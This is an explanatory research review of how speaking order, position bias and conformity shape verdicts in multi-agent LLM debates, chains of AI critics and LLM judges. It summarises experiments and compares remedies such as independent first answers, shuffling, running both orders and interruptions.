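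Zhang and colleagues blur the distinction between list order and speaking order when they describe the agents at the end of the list as speaking later. They also warn that an AI judge in a simulated court might lean towards the defendant, who speaks after the plaintiff. But their agents all wrote at the same time, so the experiment can't show what happens when one side hears the other first.

### Varying both at once

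A better test would independently vary what the second agent reads and where its statement appears. It would include only questions on which the two agents disagree when working alone, as in Xu and colleagues' debates. The first agent would write a statement, which the second agent would read before writing its own in half of the runs and not see in the other half. A separate judge model would receive the two statements in both orders. The agents would also swap roles.

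Unlike the speeches in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, the statements would have to stand on their own, with no references to "my opponent" or "the previous answer", so that the judge could read them in either order.

If the second agent gives way 40% of the time and the judge sides with the later of two conflicting statements 65% of the time, the first writer's original view should win this often:

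| | First writer's statement listed first | First writer's statement listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Second writer saw nothing | 35% | 65% |
| Second writer read the first statement | 61% | 79% |

Reading down a column shows the effect of what the second agent had read, and reading across a row shows the effect of position. The bottom-left cell corresponds to an ordinary debate transcript. The first speaker wins 61% of the time there, even though the judge prefers whatever comes last. Position should also matter less in the bottom row (18 points instead of 30), because some disagreements have disappeared before the judge sees them. If the first writer's view won no more often in the bottom row than in the top one, conformity couldn't explain the first-speaker advantage.

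In their song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues used the agents who saw no recommendations to measure position bias separately from social influence. The bias was low for most of the models and higher among people. When the songs were listed by popularity, however, a song's position and its count changed together, and the researchers acknowledge that position bias could explain part of the effect there.

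The two-agent experiment would need one more control, in which some agents reconsider their own answer without seeing the other agent's. An agent that reads another's answer also gets a second chance to think, and might change its mind for that reason alone. The judge should also answer in more than one format, because gpt-5-mini's preference reversed between formats. With 1,000 disagreements in each cell, the margin of error on the predicted 12-point difference between the two position effects would be about 6 points.

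## In a chain of AI critics, does the last critic decide?

If the last critic's output is the final verdict, that critic has more formal power than any debater or committee member. Its influence also depends on how readily it adopts the verdict it receives.

There is little direct evidence on whether the last critic decides. Experimenters have swapped the writer and the reviewer of a program, and have run three models in all six orders, both for solving problems and for evaluating a political question. None of these experiments had several critics judge one piece of work with a known right answer, so conclusions about that case are partly inferred from these experiments and from debates.

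### What the verdict rule settles in advance

Suppose three critics answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a code change is safe. They are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the last critic ignores the others and overwrites their verdict, the pipeline is only as accurate as that critic alone.

Under a majority vote, the verdict is right when at least two of the three critics are right. All three are right in 33.6% of cases, only the weakest is wrong in 22.4%, only the middle one is wrong in 14.4%, and only the strongest is wrong in 8.4%. The verdict is therefore right in 78.8% of cases, whatever the order of the critics.

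Suppose the 60% critic speaks last and can overwrite the earlier verdicts, but defers whenever the first two critics agree. The first two are both right in 56% of cases. They disagree in another 38%, and the last critic then picks the right side 60% of the time. The pipeline's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.6, which is again 78.8%. The figures match because the last critic is in effect taking a majority vote, in which its own view counts no more than either of the others', even though it announces every verdict.

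| What the last critic does | 80% critic last | 70% critic last | 60% critic last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the earlier reviews | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Defers whenever the first two agree | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Weighs each view by that critic's known accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The bottom row follows from Bayes' rule. The strongest critic's view multiplies the odds by 4, while the other two together multiply them by only 3.5, so the best verdict always matches the strongest critic's view, regardless of when that critic speaks. A majority vote does slightly worse than that critic alone.

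Real critics probably defer some of the time. Let *d* be the chance that the last critic defers when the first two agree against it. With the 60% critic last, the pipeline's accuracy is 0.6 + 0.188*d*, so deferring half the time gives 69.4%. With the 80% critic last, accuracy is 0.8 − 0.012*d*, so deferring makes little difference. The order therefore reduces accuracy most when a weak critic goes last and doesn't defer.

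A pipeline could also give every critic a veto. If these critics are equally accurate on safe and unsafe changes, a safe change would pass 33.6% of the time and an unsafe one 2.4%. Their order would make no difference unless reading two approvals discouraged the last critic from objecting.

### When the last agent's version is final

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with real code in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer that couldn't run the code either kept it or replaced it with a corrected version. Hidden tests checked whether the final program worked.

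| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The pass rate depended much more on the reviewer than on the writer. Across both writers, 210 of 232 programs passed when Claude reviewed and 194 when Codex did. With either model as the writer, 202 of 232 reviewed programs passed.

The reviewers drew on the drafts, though, rather than simply substituting their own solutions. Codex solved 72% of the problems alone, but 83% of its final programs passed when it started from Claude's drafts. Its changes to those drafts still did more harm than good, repairing 3 failing programs and breaking 13 working ones.

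Chance could explain the difference between the two mixed orders. The pipeline with Claude last passed 13 tasks that the one with Codex last failed, and the reverse happened on 5 (adjusted p = 0.144). The evidence for a difference is stronger when both models review the same Claude drafts. Only Claude's version passed on 12 tasks, and only Codex's passed on 2 (adjusted p = 0.032). This shows that a final reviewer with the power to rewrite can decide the outcome, but not what happens when the reviewer also reads another critic's verdict.

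A weak last agent can undo most of the earlier work in a chain of three models. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to cooperate in a chain and took the last model's answer as final. They tested all six orders in two setups, one where each model read only the previous answer and one where each read all the earlier answers.

| Position of the weakest model | General knowledge | School mathematics |
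|---|---|---|
| Last | 44% to 56% | 61% to 72% |
| First or second | 69% to 78% | 90% to 96% |

With worked examples in the prompt, the weakest model scored 41% and 52% alone, while the other two scored about 70% and 90%. When it went last, it did somewhat better than alone, but much worse than if it had copied the previous model's answer. Reading all the earlier answers didn't solve the problem. The models were solving problems rather than critiquing answers. The weakest had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the gap in ability was probably larger than in most review teams.

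One way to limit the damage is to restrict when a reviewer may overrule a proposal. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared reviewers that had broad power to override with reviewers whose overrides had to pass an evidence check. On 96 spatial tasks, the check raised the share of exactly optimal results by 6.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but lowered it by 2.1 points for Mistral Small.

A second round of review by the same model is no safeguard either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the second round increased false alarms by 62% and lowered overall performance.

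### How often does a later critic keep its own view?

The best evidence on the value of *d* comes from a chain of evaluators. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials. Every agent read the same official evidence, and each agent after the first also received the previous agent's verdict and reason. The study ran all six orders of the three models, as well as chains that used only one model.

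They also recorded each model's solo verdict, reached from the evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the verdict an agent received differed from its solo verdict. The agent repeated the received verdict unchanged in 58% of these cases and returned exactly to its solo verdict in only 22%. On average, it moved about a quarter of the way from the received verdict toward its own. A last critic that behaved this way could change the verdict but would mostly pass on the one it received.

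The first agent didn't control the outcome either. In some chains, Hsu and colleagues showed it ten social media comments that mostly supported recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's verdict towards recall by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third and last agent's by 0.078, less than half of the original shift.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the chain "does not matter at all", but this applies only to how much of the comments' effect survived. The orders did differ in how far agents moved from their solo verdicts (p = 0.001), and the pattern was present even when nobody had seen the comments. The experiment used one political topic with no right answer, so it can't show which order is better.

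Most of the influence came from the written reasons. Later agents moved 0.097 from their solo verdicts when they received a verdict and a reason, 0.067 with only the reason, and 0.021 with only the verdict and a confidence score. This complicates the cascade model's advice to pass on the evidence behind a verdict so that later speakers can correct mistakes. Fewer than 5% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so a critic can pass on a slant through its reason without giving the next critic anything to check.

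Under other conditions, a score alone is enough to sway a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Their acceptance rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

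The average drop was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. That is mildly reassuring for chains of code critics, but the code review result comes from just five pieces of code. In a separate test on company data with human labels, an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments towards the wrong label. A later critic can therefore miss the earlier mistakes it was added to catch.

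#### Outnumbered judges

A last critic may also face two earlier critics who agree with each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation in panels of AI judges. The judges read a debate about a scientific or technical claim, gave their own verdicts, and deliberated for three rounds. To create disagreement, the researchers had given some judges an accurate belief about the topic and others a false one.

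In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their verdict 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. If the 60% critic in the earlier example gave way at these rates, the pipeline would be right about 65% or 70% of the time.

Being right didn't keep minority judges from changing their answers. Without a consensus requirement, those with the accurate belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the right answer only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, judges with the accurate belief changed their answers less often than those with the false belief (19% versus 26%), although chance could explain this reversal in panels of this size.

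These judges had all committed to a verdict before reading the others. A last critic that reads two reviews before forming a view could defer to them more often, as GPT-4.1 did when it spoke second in the moral debates.

The study can't show whether reading order matters, because every judge had the same average position in the transcript. The judges wrote simultaneously, and the transcript listed their arguments in one order for the first round and in reverse for the second, which guards against an order effect.

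Agents in some simulated panels rarely change their votes. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, with eleven jurors usually voting guilty at first. Seventeen of 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict, and juries of GPT-4o agents averaged about one changed vote per run. The jurors were playing characters with strong biases, which probably made them more stubborn than critics would be. Ersoz let a model choose who spoke next and didn't test different speaking orders.

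### When another agent gives the verdict

Many of these problems change if the last critic doesn't decide the verdict. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a code-review pipeline in which three reviewers work in parallel without seeing each other's output, so none can defer to another. A meta-reviewer then reads all three reviews and is instructed to prefer the position backed by concrete evidence about the code.

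Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, found signs that the first review counts most in this setting. They compared reviewers' scores with final decisions on 50 conference papers, and estimated that the first-listed review had a weight of 0.255 when GPT-4o decided and 0.193 when people did. But they didn't reorder the reviews, so the first ones may have had more influence on GPT-4o because they were more convincing, not because they came first. Fifty papers are also too few to estimate the weights of up to five reviewers precisely.

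A critic can change the verdict without having the last word. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which one model judged which of two answers was better, a critic challenged the judgment, and the first model then gave the final verdict. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the two answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on one of their two test sets.

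| Arrangement | Verdicts unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini judges alone | 79% |
| After three rounds with another copy as critic | 65% |
| After three rounds with a critic built to ignore answer order | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini reads four models' judgments and gives its own | 82% |

With an ordinary critic, almost all of the fall came in the first round, and other models and other kinds of bias showed a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure doesn't quite establish that. They encouraged the critic to disagree, and a contrary critic could make verdicts less stable even between identical runs. The results do suggest that a critic's quality affects the verdict even when another agent delivers it. In the last arrangement, the researchers shuffled the four judgments, so the result is weak evidence about which judgment had the most influence.

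The final step can matter more than the choice of agents. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had a team of different models answer 42 tasks and varied only the method for turning their answers into one. The team's answer won 81% of comparisons with a single model's answer when a judge picked the best one, 50% when the team voted, and 18% when a model blended them all. The judges that picked the answers also helped score them, and independent judges found effects in the same direction but less than half as large. If the same is true of reviews, a last critic that merges everyone's comments could lose the most important objection.

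Requiring agents to agree has mixed effects. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules with three consensus rules in teams of three Llama 3 8B agents. Consensus scored 2.8% higher on knowledge questions, while voting scored 13.2% higher on reasoning questions. Nearly all of the voting advantage came from murder mysteries, where voting averaged 55% and consensus 28%, and from reading comprehension. Voting and consensus were level on the third reasoning test.

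Kaesberg and colleagues aimed to change only the decision rule, but the rule also changed how long the teams talked. Voting teams had to talk for three rounds before they voted. Consensus teams could stop as soon as enough agents agreed, which took 1.4 rounds on average. Each agent in a consensus team stated whether it agreed with the previous message, so an early answer could become the verdict before anyone developed an alternative. Having every agent draft an answer before the discussion improved results by up to 3.3%. The experiment didn't vary turn order, so it can't show which speaker benefited from the early agreement.

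The AI judges in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also did worse when they had to agree. Forced consensus lowered the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49% to 44%, while a simple vote after the debate was 54% accurate. Among human judges, a vote was 62.5% accurate, and discussion barely changed individual accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

### Late speakers in negotiations

Results from debates that end in a vote mostly suggest that a last critic would lose influence. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, for example, the strong agent lost influence when it spoke last. Two negotiation experiments showed the opposite.

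*AI Tour Meeting* (2026) had three agents plan a group trip in 50 simulated meetings, and rotated them through the speaking positions. When the agents' preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. When their preferences matched, position made no significant difference. The later speakers could use what they had heard to design a plan the others would accept. Similarly, most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted.

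In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents representing people with different priorities negotiated a shared budget. The final budget was significantly closer to the preferences of agents who spoke later. A budget can move part of the way towards each new speaker's preferences, much like the running average described earlier.

A last critic could gain in the same way when the verdict is a severity score or a list of requested changes, because both leave room for compromise. A yes-or-no question, such as whether an attacker can get past a login check, leaves less room.

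## How should a debate or review protocol handle turn order?

Turn order affects a verdict in two main ways. A later speaker may give up its own view after reading earlier ones, and a judge may give extra weight to what it reads first or last. Most remedies address only one of these effects, so no single rule suits every protocol. For a typical AI review system, the best default is probably to have every critic write before reading the others, and to have a separate judge read the reviews in more than one order.

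### Independent first answers

The simplest remedy is for each agent to record an answer and its reasons before seeing anyone else's. This prevents a late speaker's view from being lost before anyone hears it, as seems to happen in the debates by Xu and colleagues. It requires one extra call per agent but adds little time, since the agents can work in parallel.

The recorded answers also show which agents switched to another agent's answer. Pitre and colleagues begin their debates this way, then let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own for up to four more rounds. If the agents still disagree, a moderator decides. When the researchers told one agent to dominate, their measure of how evenly influence was spread fell by 83%. In debates about exam questions, more even influence was correlated with more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.55). But an agent may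 have the most influence because it is usually right, so a low score is only a reason to read the transcript.

Often a protocol doesn't need discussion and can instead take a plain majority vote over independent answers, which turn order can't affect. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, such a vote beat ordinary debate in about half of the 27 combinations of model and task.

Having agents answer independently first doesn't prevent conformity once they start reading one another's answers. It can also make an agent that rarely revises its answers keep defending a bad first one. And if one verdict is much more likely from the start, a weak critic writing alone may always give that verdict, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Such a critic needs a second turn after reading a stronger critic's review.

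### Simultaneous rounds

When debaters argue over several rounds, having them write at the same time stops one side from always having an extra reply. Carro and colleagues chose this format for their 2026 study of human and AI judges because their earlier sequential debates had favoured the second debater. They also swapped the order of the arguments within each round to offset position bias.

The swap is necessary because the judge reads the statements one after the other, even though the debaters write them simultaneously. If the program always pastes Alice's statement above Bob's, the judge reads Bob's last in every round.

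The main drawback of simultaneous rounds is that they slow the argument. Every reply comes a round late, and nobody can answer claims made in the final round. Motger and colleagues describe hybrid protocols that alternate simultaneous and sequential phases. The simultaneous phases keep views diverse and the sequential ones help agents converge, but the system becomes harder to coordinate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats, so the main argument for simultaneous rounds is fairness to the debaters.

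### Random and rotating order

Randomizing turn order takes almost no effort and, on average, keeps the last-speaker advantage from favoring either agent. Suppose agents A and B are equally good and whoever speaks last wins 60% of the time. If A always speaks last, A wins 60% of the cases. If a coin toss decides the order, A speaks last in half of them and wins (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50% overall.

In each individual case, though, one side still has a 60% chance of winning because of a coin toss, and just as many verdicts depend on the order as before. This matters little when developers use verdicts to train debaters, because they are trying to avoid systematically rewarding one debater for its position, but it matters much more to someone whose one code change was rejected.

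Random order probably won't improve accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests 20 times and found no significant difference in accuracy between fixed and random positions.

Rotating the order between rounds guarantees each agent a turn in each position, but it may come too late to preserve differing views. In a sequential debate, only the first statement is independent of the others. If every agent adopts that statement's view in round one, letting another agent open round two won't bring back the lost views.

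### Running both orders

A better safeguard for a single case is to run it in both orders and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie, but a review system could send the case to a person instead.

That could be many cases. When the four judges tested by Zarei and colleagues had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models were inconsistent on 25% to 76% of pairs. Letting a judge answer "equal" can make it look more consistent than it is, so Zarei and colleagues also count the pairs on which it picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

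*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a verdict is less reliable if it flips when the two answers swap order. Four small open models judged 534 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. When the verdict held in both orders, it was right 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. When it flipped, the verdict from the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

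A flip is therefore a useful warning, but a consistent verdict can easily be wrong. These judges were consistent on only about half to two thirds of the pairs, and at least 31% of their consistent verdicts were wrong. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that using both answer orders had little effect on accuracy in their debates.

Judging finished texts in both orders doubles the number of judgments. For a live sequential debate, a team has to rerun the debate with the other side opening, as Carro and colleagues did in 2025, which doubles the number of debates too. With more than two views, the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three views to 120 for five. A compromise is to rotate the list so that each view appears once in each place, which takes only five runs for five views.

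Shaik and colleagues may have found a way to avoid swapping the order in every case. They trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that wouldn't, the classifier ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time. A team could swap only the risky cases, but the researchers didn't test how much computation that would save, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

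Some verdicts flip even when the order stays the same. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, but they ran the models on their own hardware with all randomness turned off. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges on a hosted platform changed some verdicts between identical runs, even at temperature zero. A team that uses hosted models needs to measure how often this happens before attributing a flip to the order.

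### Shuffling the views before the judge reads them

When several critics write their reviews independently, a program can shuffle the reviews before a judge model reads them. This stops one critic from always having the favoured position, but as with random speaking order, a single shuffle is fair only on average.

The effect of that single shuffle depends heavily on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the cases in which a judge picked the same slot both before and after a swap. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the later slot 794 times and the earlier one once. GPT-4o mini favoured the later slot by 273 to 27, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by only 68 to 38. With a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, a single shuffle would decide many close cases. Giving several judges different orders and combining their verdicts is safer, as is showing one judge several orders.

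Shuffling can't undo conformity. If the critics wrote in sequence, the later reviews may already repeat the earlier ones, wherever they now appear.

### A right of reply

In a chain of critics, a right of reply would give the first critic another turn to answer what the later ones wrote.

Giving one side a chance to reply also lets that side speak last. To address this, a protocol can ban new claims from the final turn or have both sides write their final replies simultaneously. Neither helps if the judge can't tell a good reply from a bad one, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges often ignored valid objections.

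In *Writeup*, a 2020 account of debate experiments at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues worried that both the first and the last mover could have an advantage. Their debaters were people arguing about tricky physics problems, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or took control of how everyone approached the problem. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's case instead of building their own.

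Their revised rules therefore gave both sides the same tasks at the same time:

1. Each debater writes a short argument of two to four claims.
2. Each then writes objections to the other's argument.
3. Each decides which objections to concede and which to challenge.
4. A new round examines one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

Each round narrows the debate until the judge only has to assess a small claim. A debater can also question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which makes it harder for the opponent to change its story. Barnes and colleagues thought these rules were promising but did not measure how much they reduced order effects. The rules also require more turns, and they work poorly when an argument is so large that neither debater can find the flaw.

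### A verdict from someone else

A protocol can remove the last speaker's formal power by having someone else decide the verdict. A vote is the cleanest way to do this if the voters formed their views independently. A separate judge can weigh reasons as well as count votes, but requires another model call and may have its own position bias. Neither method can recover a view that a critic dropped before writing.

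Adding judges doesn't always help. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their multi-judge methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels, even with more judges.

### Putting the most common answer last

Other protocols use order deliberately. Zhang and colleagues found that models often favoured the last answers in a list, so they designed Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC) to put the most trustworthy answer last. They treat agreement as a sign that an answer is true.

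Each agent first answers alone. MADC then scores each agent by how many of the others gave the same answer, and lists the answers from the lowest score to the highest. Suppose five of ten agents answer A, three answer B and two answer C. The agents that chose A score 4, those that chose B score 2 and those that chose C score 1, so the list runs C, C, B, B, B, A, A, A, A, A. All ten agents read it and revise their answers. The program can repeat this every round without changing the rest of the prompt.

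Where MADC helped, it raised accuracy by 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points over ordinary debate. The table also compares it with a plain vote.

| Model and task | Plain vote | Ordinary debate | MADC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, geometry | 64.0% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
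| qwen-plus, logic | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| qwen-turbo, mathematics | 76.8% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

The method's largest gains are in the top three rows, where ordinary debate had done much worse than a plain vote. MADC mostly recovered what debate had lost, and in two of those rows the vote was still better. The fourth row is more encouraging because MADC clearly beat both ordinary debate and the vote. MADC seems to need a fairly large group. With only three agents, it lowered the Qwen2.5-7B geometry score from 59.2% to 58.0%.

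The main risk is that MADC amplifies a shared error. Suppose the new order moves ten verdicts to the most common answer. If that answer is right in seven of these cases and the abandoned one was right in the other three, the group gains four right answers. If the numbers are reversed, it loses four. Zhang and colleagues argue that agreement among independent agents implies reliability, but their agents were copies of one model and probably made many of the same mistakes.

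### Putting the stronger agent first

In Xu and colleagues' turn-taking debates, accuracy was higher when the stronger agent spoke first. This finding is compatible with MADC, which only rearranges answers the agents have already written.

Both methods need a way to tell which view deserves the advantage. MADC uses agreement, while a team that puts its strongest agent first relies on past accuracy. Going first will also make that agent's errors spread more easily.

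Sometimes the stronger agent has to speak last, for example because its job is to check the others' work. Xu and colleagues tried to offset this with prompts based on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes how readily someone accommodates other people's views. The table shows the percentage-point change from the same debates without such a prompt. The stronger agent spoke last in all of them.

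| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered nearly half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. This brought the team's accuracy to 68.1%, slightly below the 68.8% it reached when the strong agent spoke first. Having the strong agent speak first is therefore the better option where possible.

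Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose by another 3 points, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weak agents were sometimes right, and the prompt probably made them too quick to give in. A team that misjudges which agent is stronger could also get the result in the third row of the table.

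### Letting agents interrupt

In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) let listeners interrupt a speaker before a mistake grows into a long argument. The speaker writes a full message, but the program reveals it one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the listeners choose whether to keep listening or interrupt, and rate the urgency from 0 to 9. The interrupter with the highest rating speaks next, and the program discards the rest of the message. The debate ends after about 500 tokens, and the majority answer wins.

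The researchers tested three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 exam questions, giving the copies a mix of right and wrong starting answers. They compared interruptions with a fixed order and with a dynamic order, in which the most urgent agent spoke next but nobody could interrupt.

| Starting answers | Fixed order | Dynamic order | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, one right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
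| One wrong, two right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

The fixed order always put a wrong agent first, so it is a weak baseline. Interruptions added 5 to 6 points compared with the dynamic order.

An immediate vote would have been right every time in the bottom row and never in the top row. If the two situations are equally common, its accuracy averages 50%, compared with 64% for debate with interruptions. But if the starting majority is right in more than about 70% of these disputes, an immediate vote is better than a debate.

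Interruptions also became riskier as the debate went on. Early on, agents who interrupted were generally more likely to persuade others if they had the right answer, but after about 300 tokens, those with a wrong answer were more persuasive. A designer could therefore allow interruptions only in the first half of a debate, though the evidence comes from one small model and one set of questions.

### Should juniors speak first?

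Some human groups ask junior members to speak first, as the Sanhedrin did in capital cases, so that they don't defer to their seniors. But Xu and colleagues warn that a junior who speaks first can anchor a discussion so firmly that senior colleagues never fully recover. They didn't test this on people, but in their AI debates, accuracy was lower when the two weaker agents went first.

There is less reason to have juniors speak first when the participants are AI agents, because they needn't be told which of them is stronger. In a human committee, it makes more sense for everyone to write down an opinion before anyone speaks. The juniors can still open the discussion, but the seniors' views are already on record.

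### Matching the remedy to the protocol

| Protocol | Main concern | Try first | Add if the stakes are high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent critics and one judge model | Position in the prompt | Shuffled reviews | Several orders, with flips sent to a person |
| Critics in a chain | Conformity and the last critic's power | Independent first reviews and a separate verdict | A reply for earlier critics |
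| Debaters with fixed sides | The extra reply and position in the prompt | Simultaneous rounds | Both orders for the judge |
| Agents that answer in turn and vote | Conformity | Independent first answers | Strongest agent first |
| Debates used for training | Rewarding a debater for its position | Random order | Both orders for a sample of debates |
| Human committee | Deference and anchoring | Written opinions before discussion | Simultaneous vote |

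MADC suits large groups of agents that read a list of independent answers, but only if it beats a plain vote on past questions. Interruptions are worth testing where the starting majority is often wrong.

### A test any team can run

Findings from other models and prompts may not carry over, so a team should measure the effect in its own system:

1. Ask each agent for its answer alone, and keep only the contested cases, where the answers differ.
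2. Run the protocol in both orders, keeping the models, instructions and assigned sides the same.
3. Count how often the last speaker's original answer became the verdict. Report separately any verdicts that match neither side's original answer.
4. Rerun some cases in the same order to see how often verdicts change by chance.
5. Where the right answer is known, compare accuracy between the orders.

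To have an 80% chance of telling a true last-speaker win rate of 60% from parity, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs about

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent cases. Smaller effects need many more.

| True last-speaker win rate | Contested cases needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

If 45% of questions are contested, as in Xu and colleagues' debates, it would take about 430 questions to get 194 contested cases. Ten versions of the same code change don't count as ten independent cases.

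The formula assumes that each case is run once, in a random order. Running every case in both orders usually takes fewer cases, because the team can ignore those that the same side wins both times. The team then compares how often the last speaker wins both runs with how often the first speaker does. If the last speaker wins both runs in 30% of cases and the first speaker wins both in 10%, the last speaker's overall win rate is still 60%, but about 73 cases, or 146 runs, are enough to detect the advantage.
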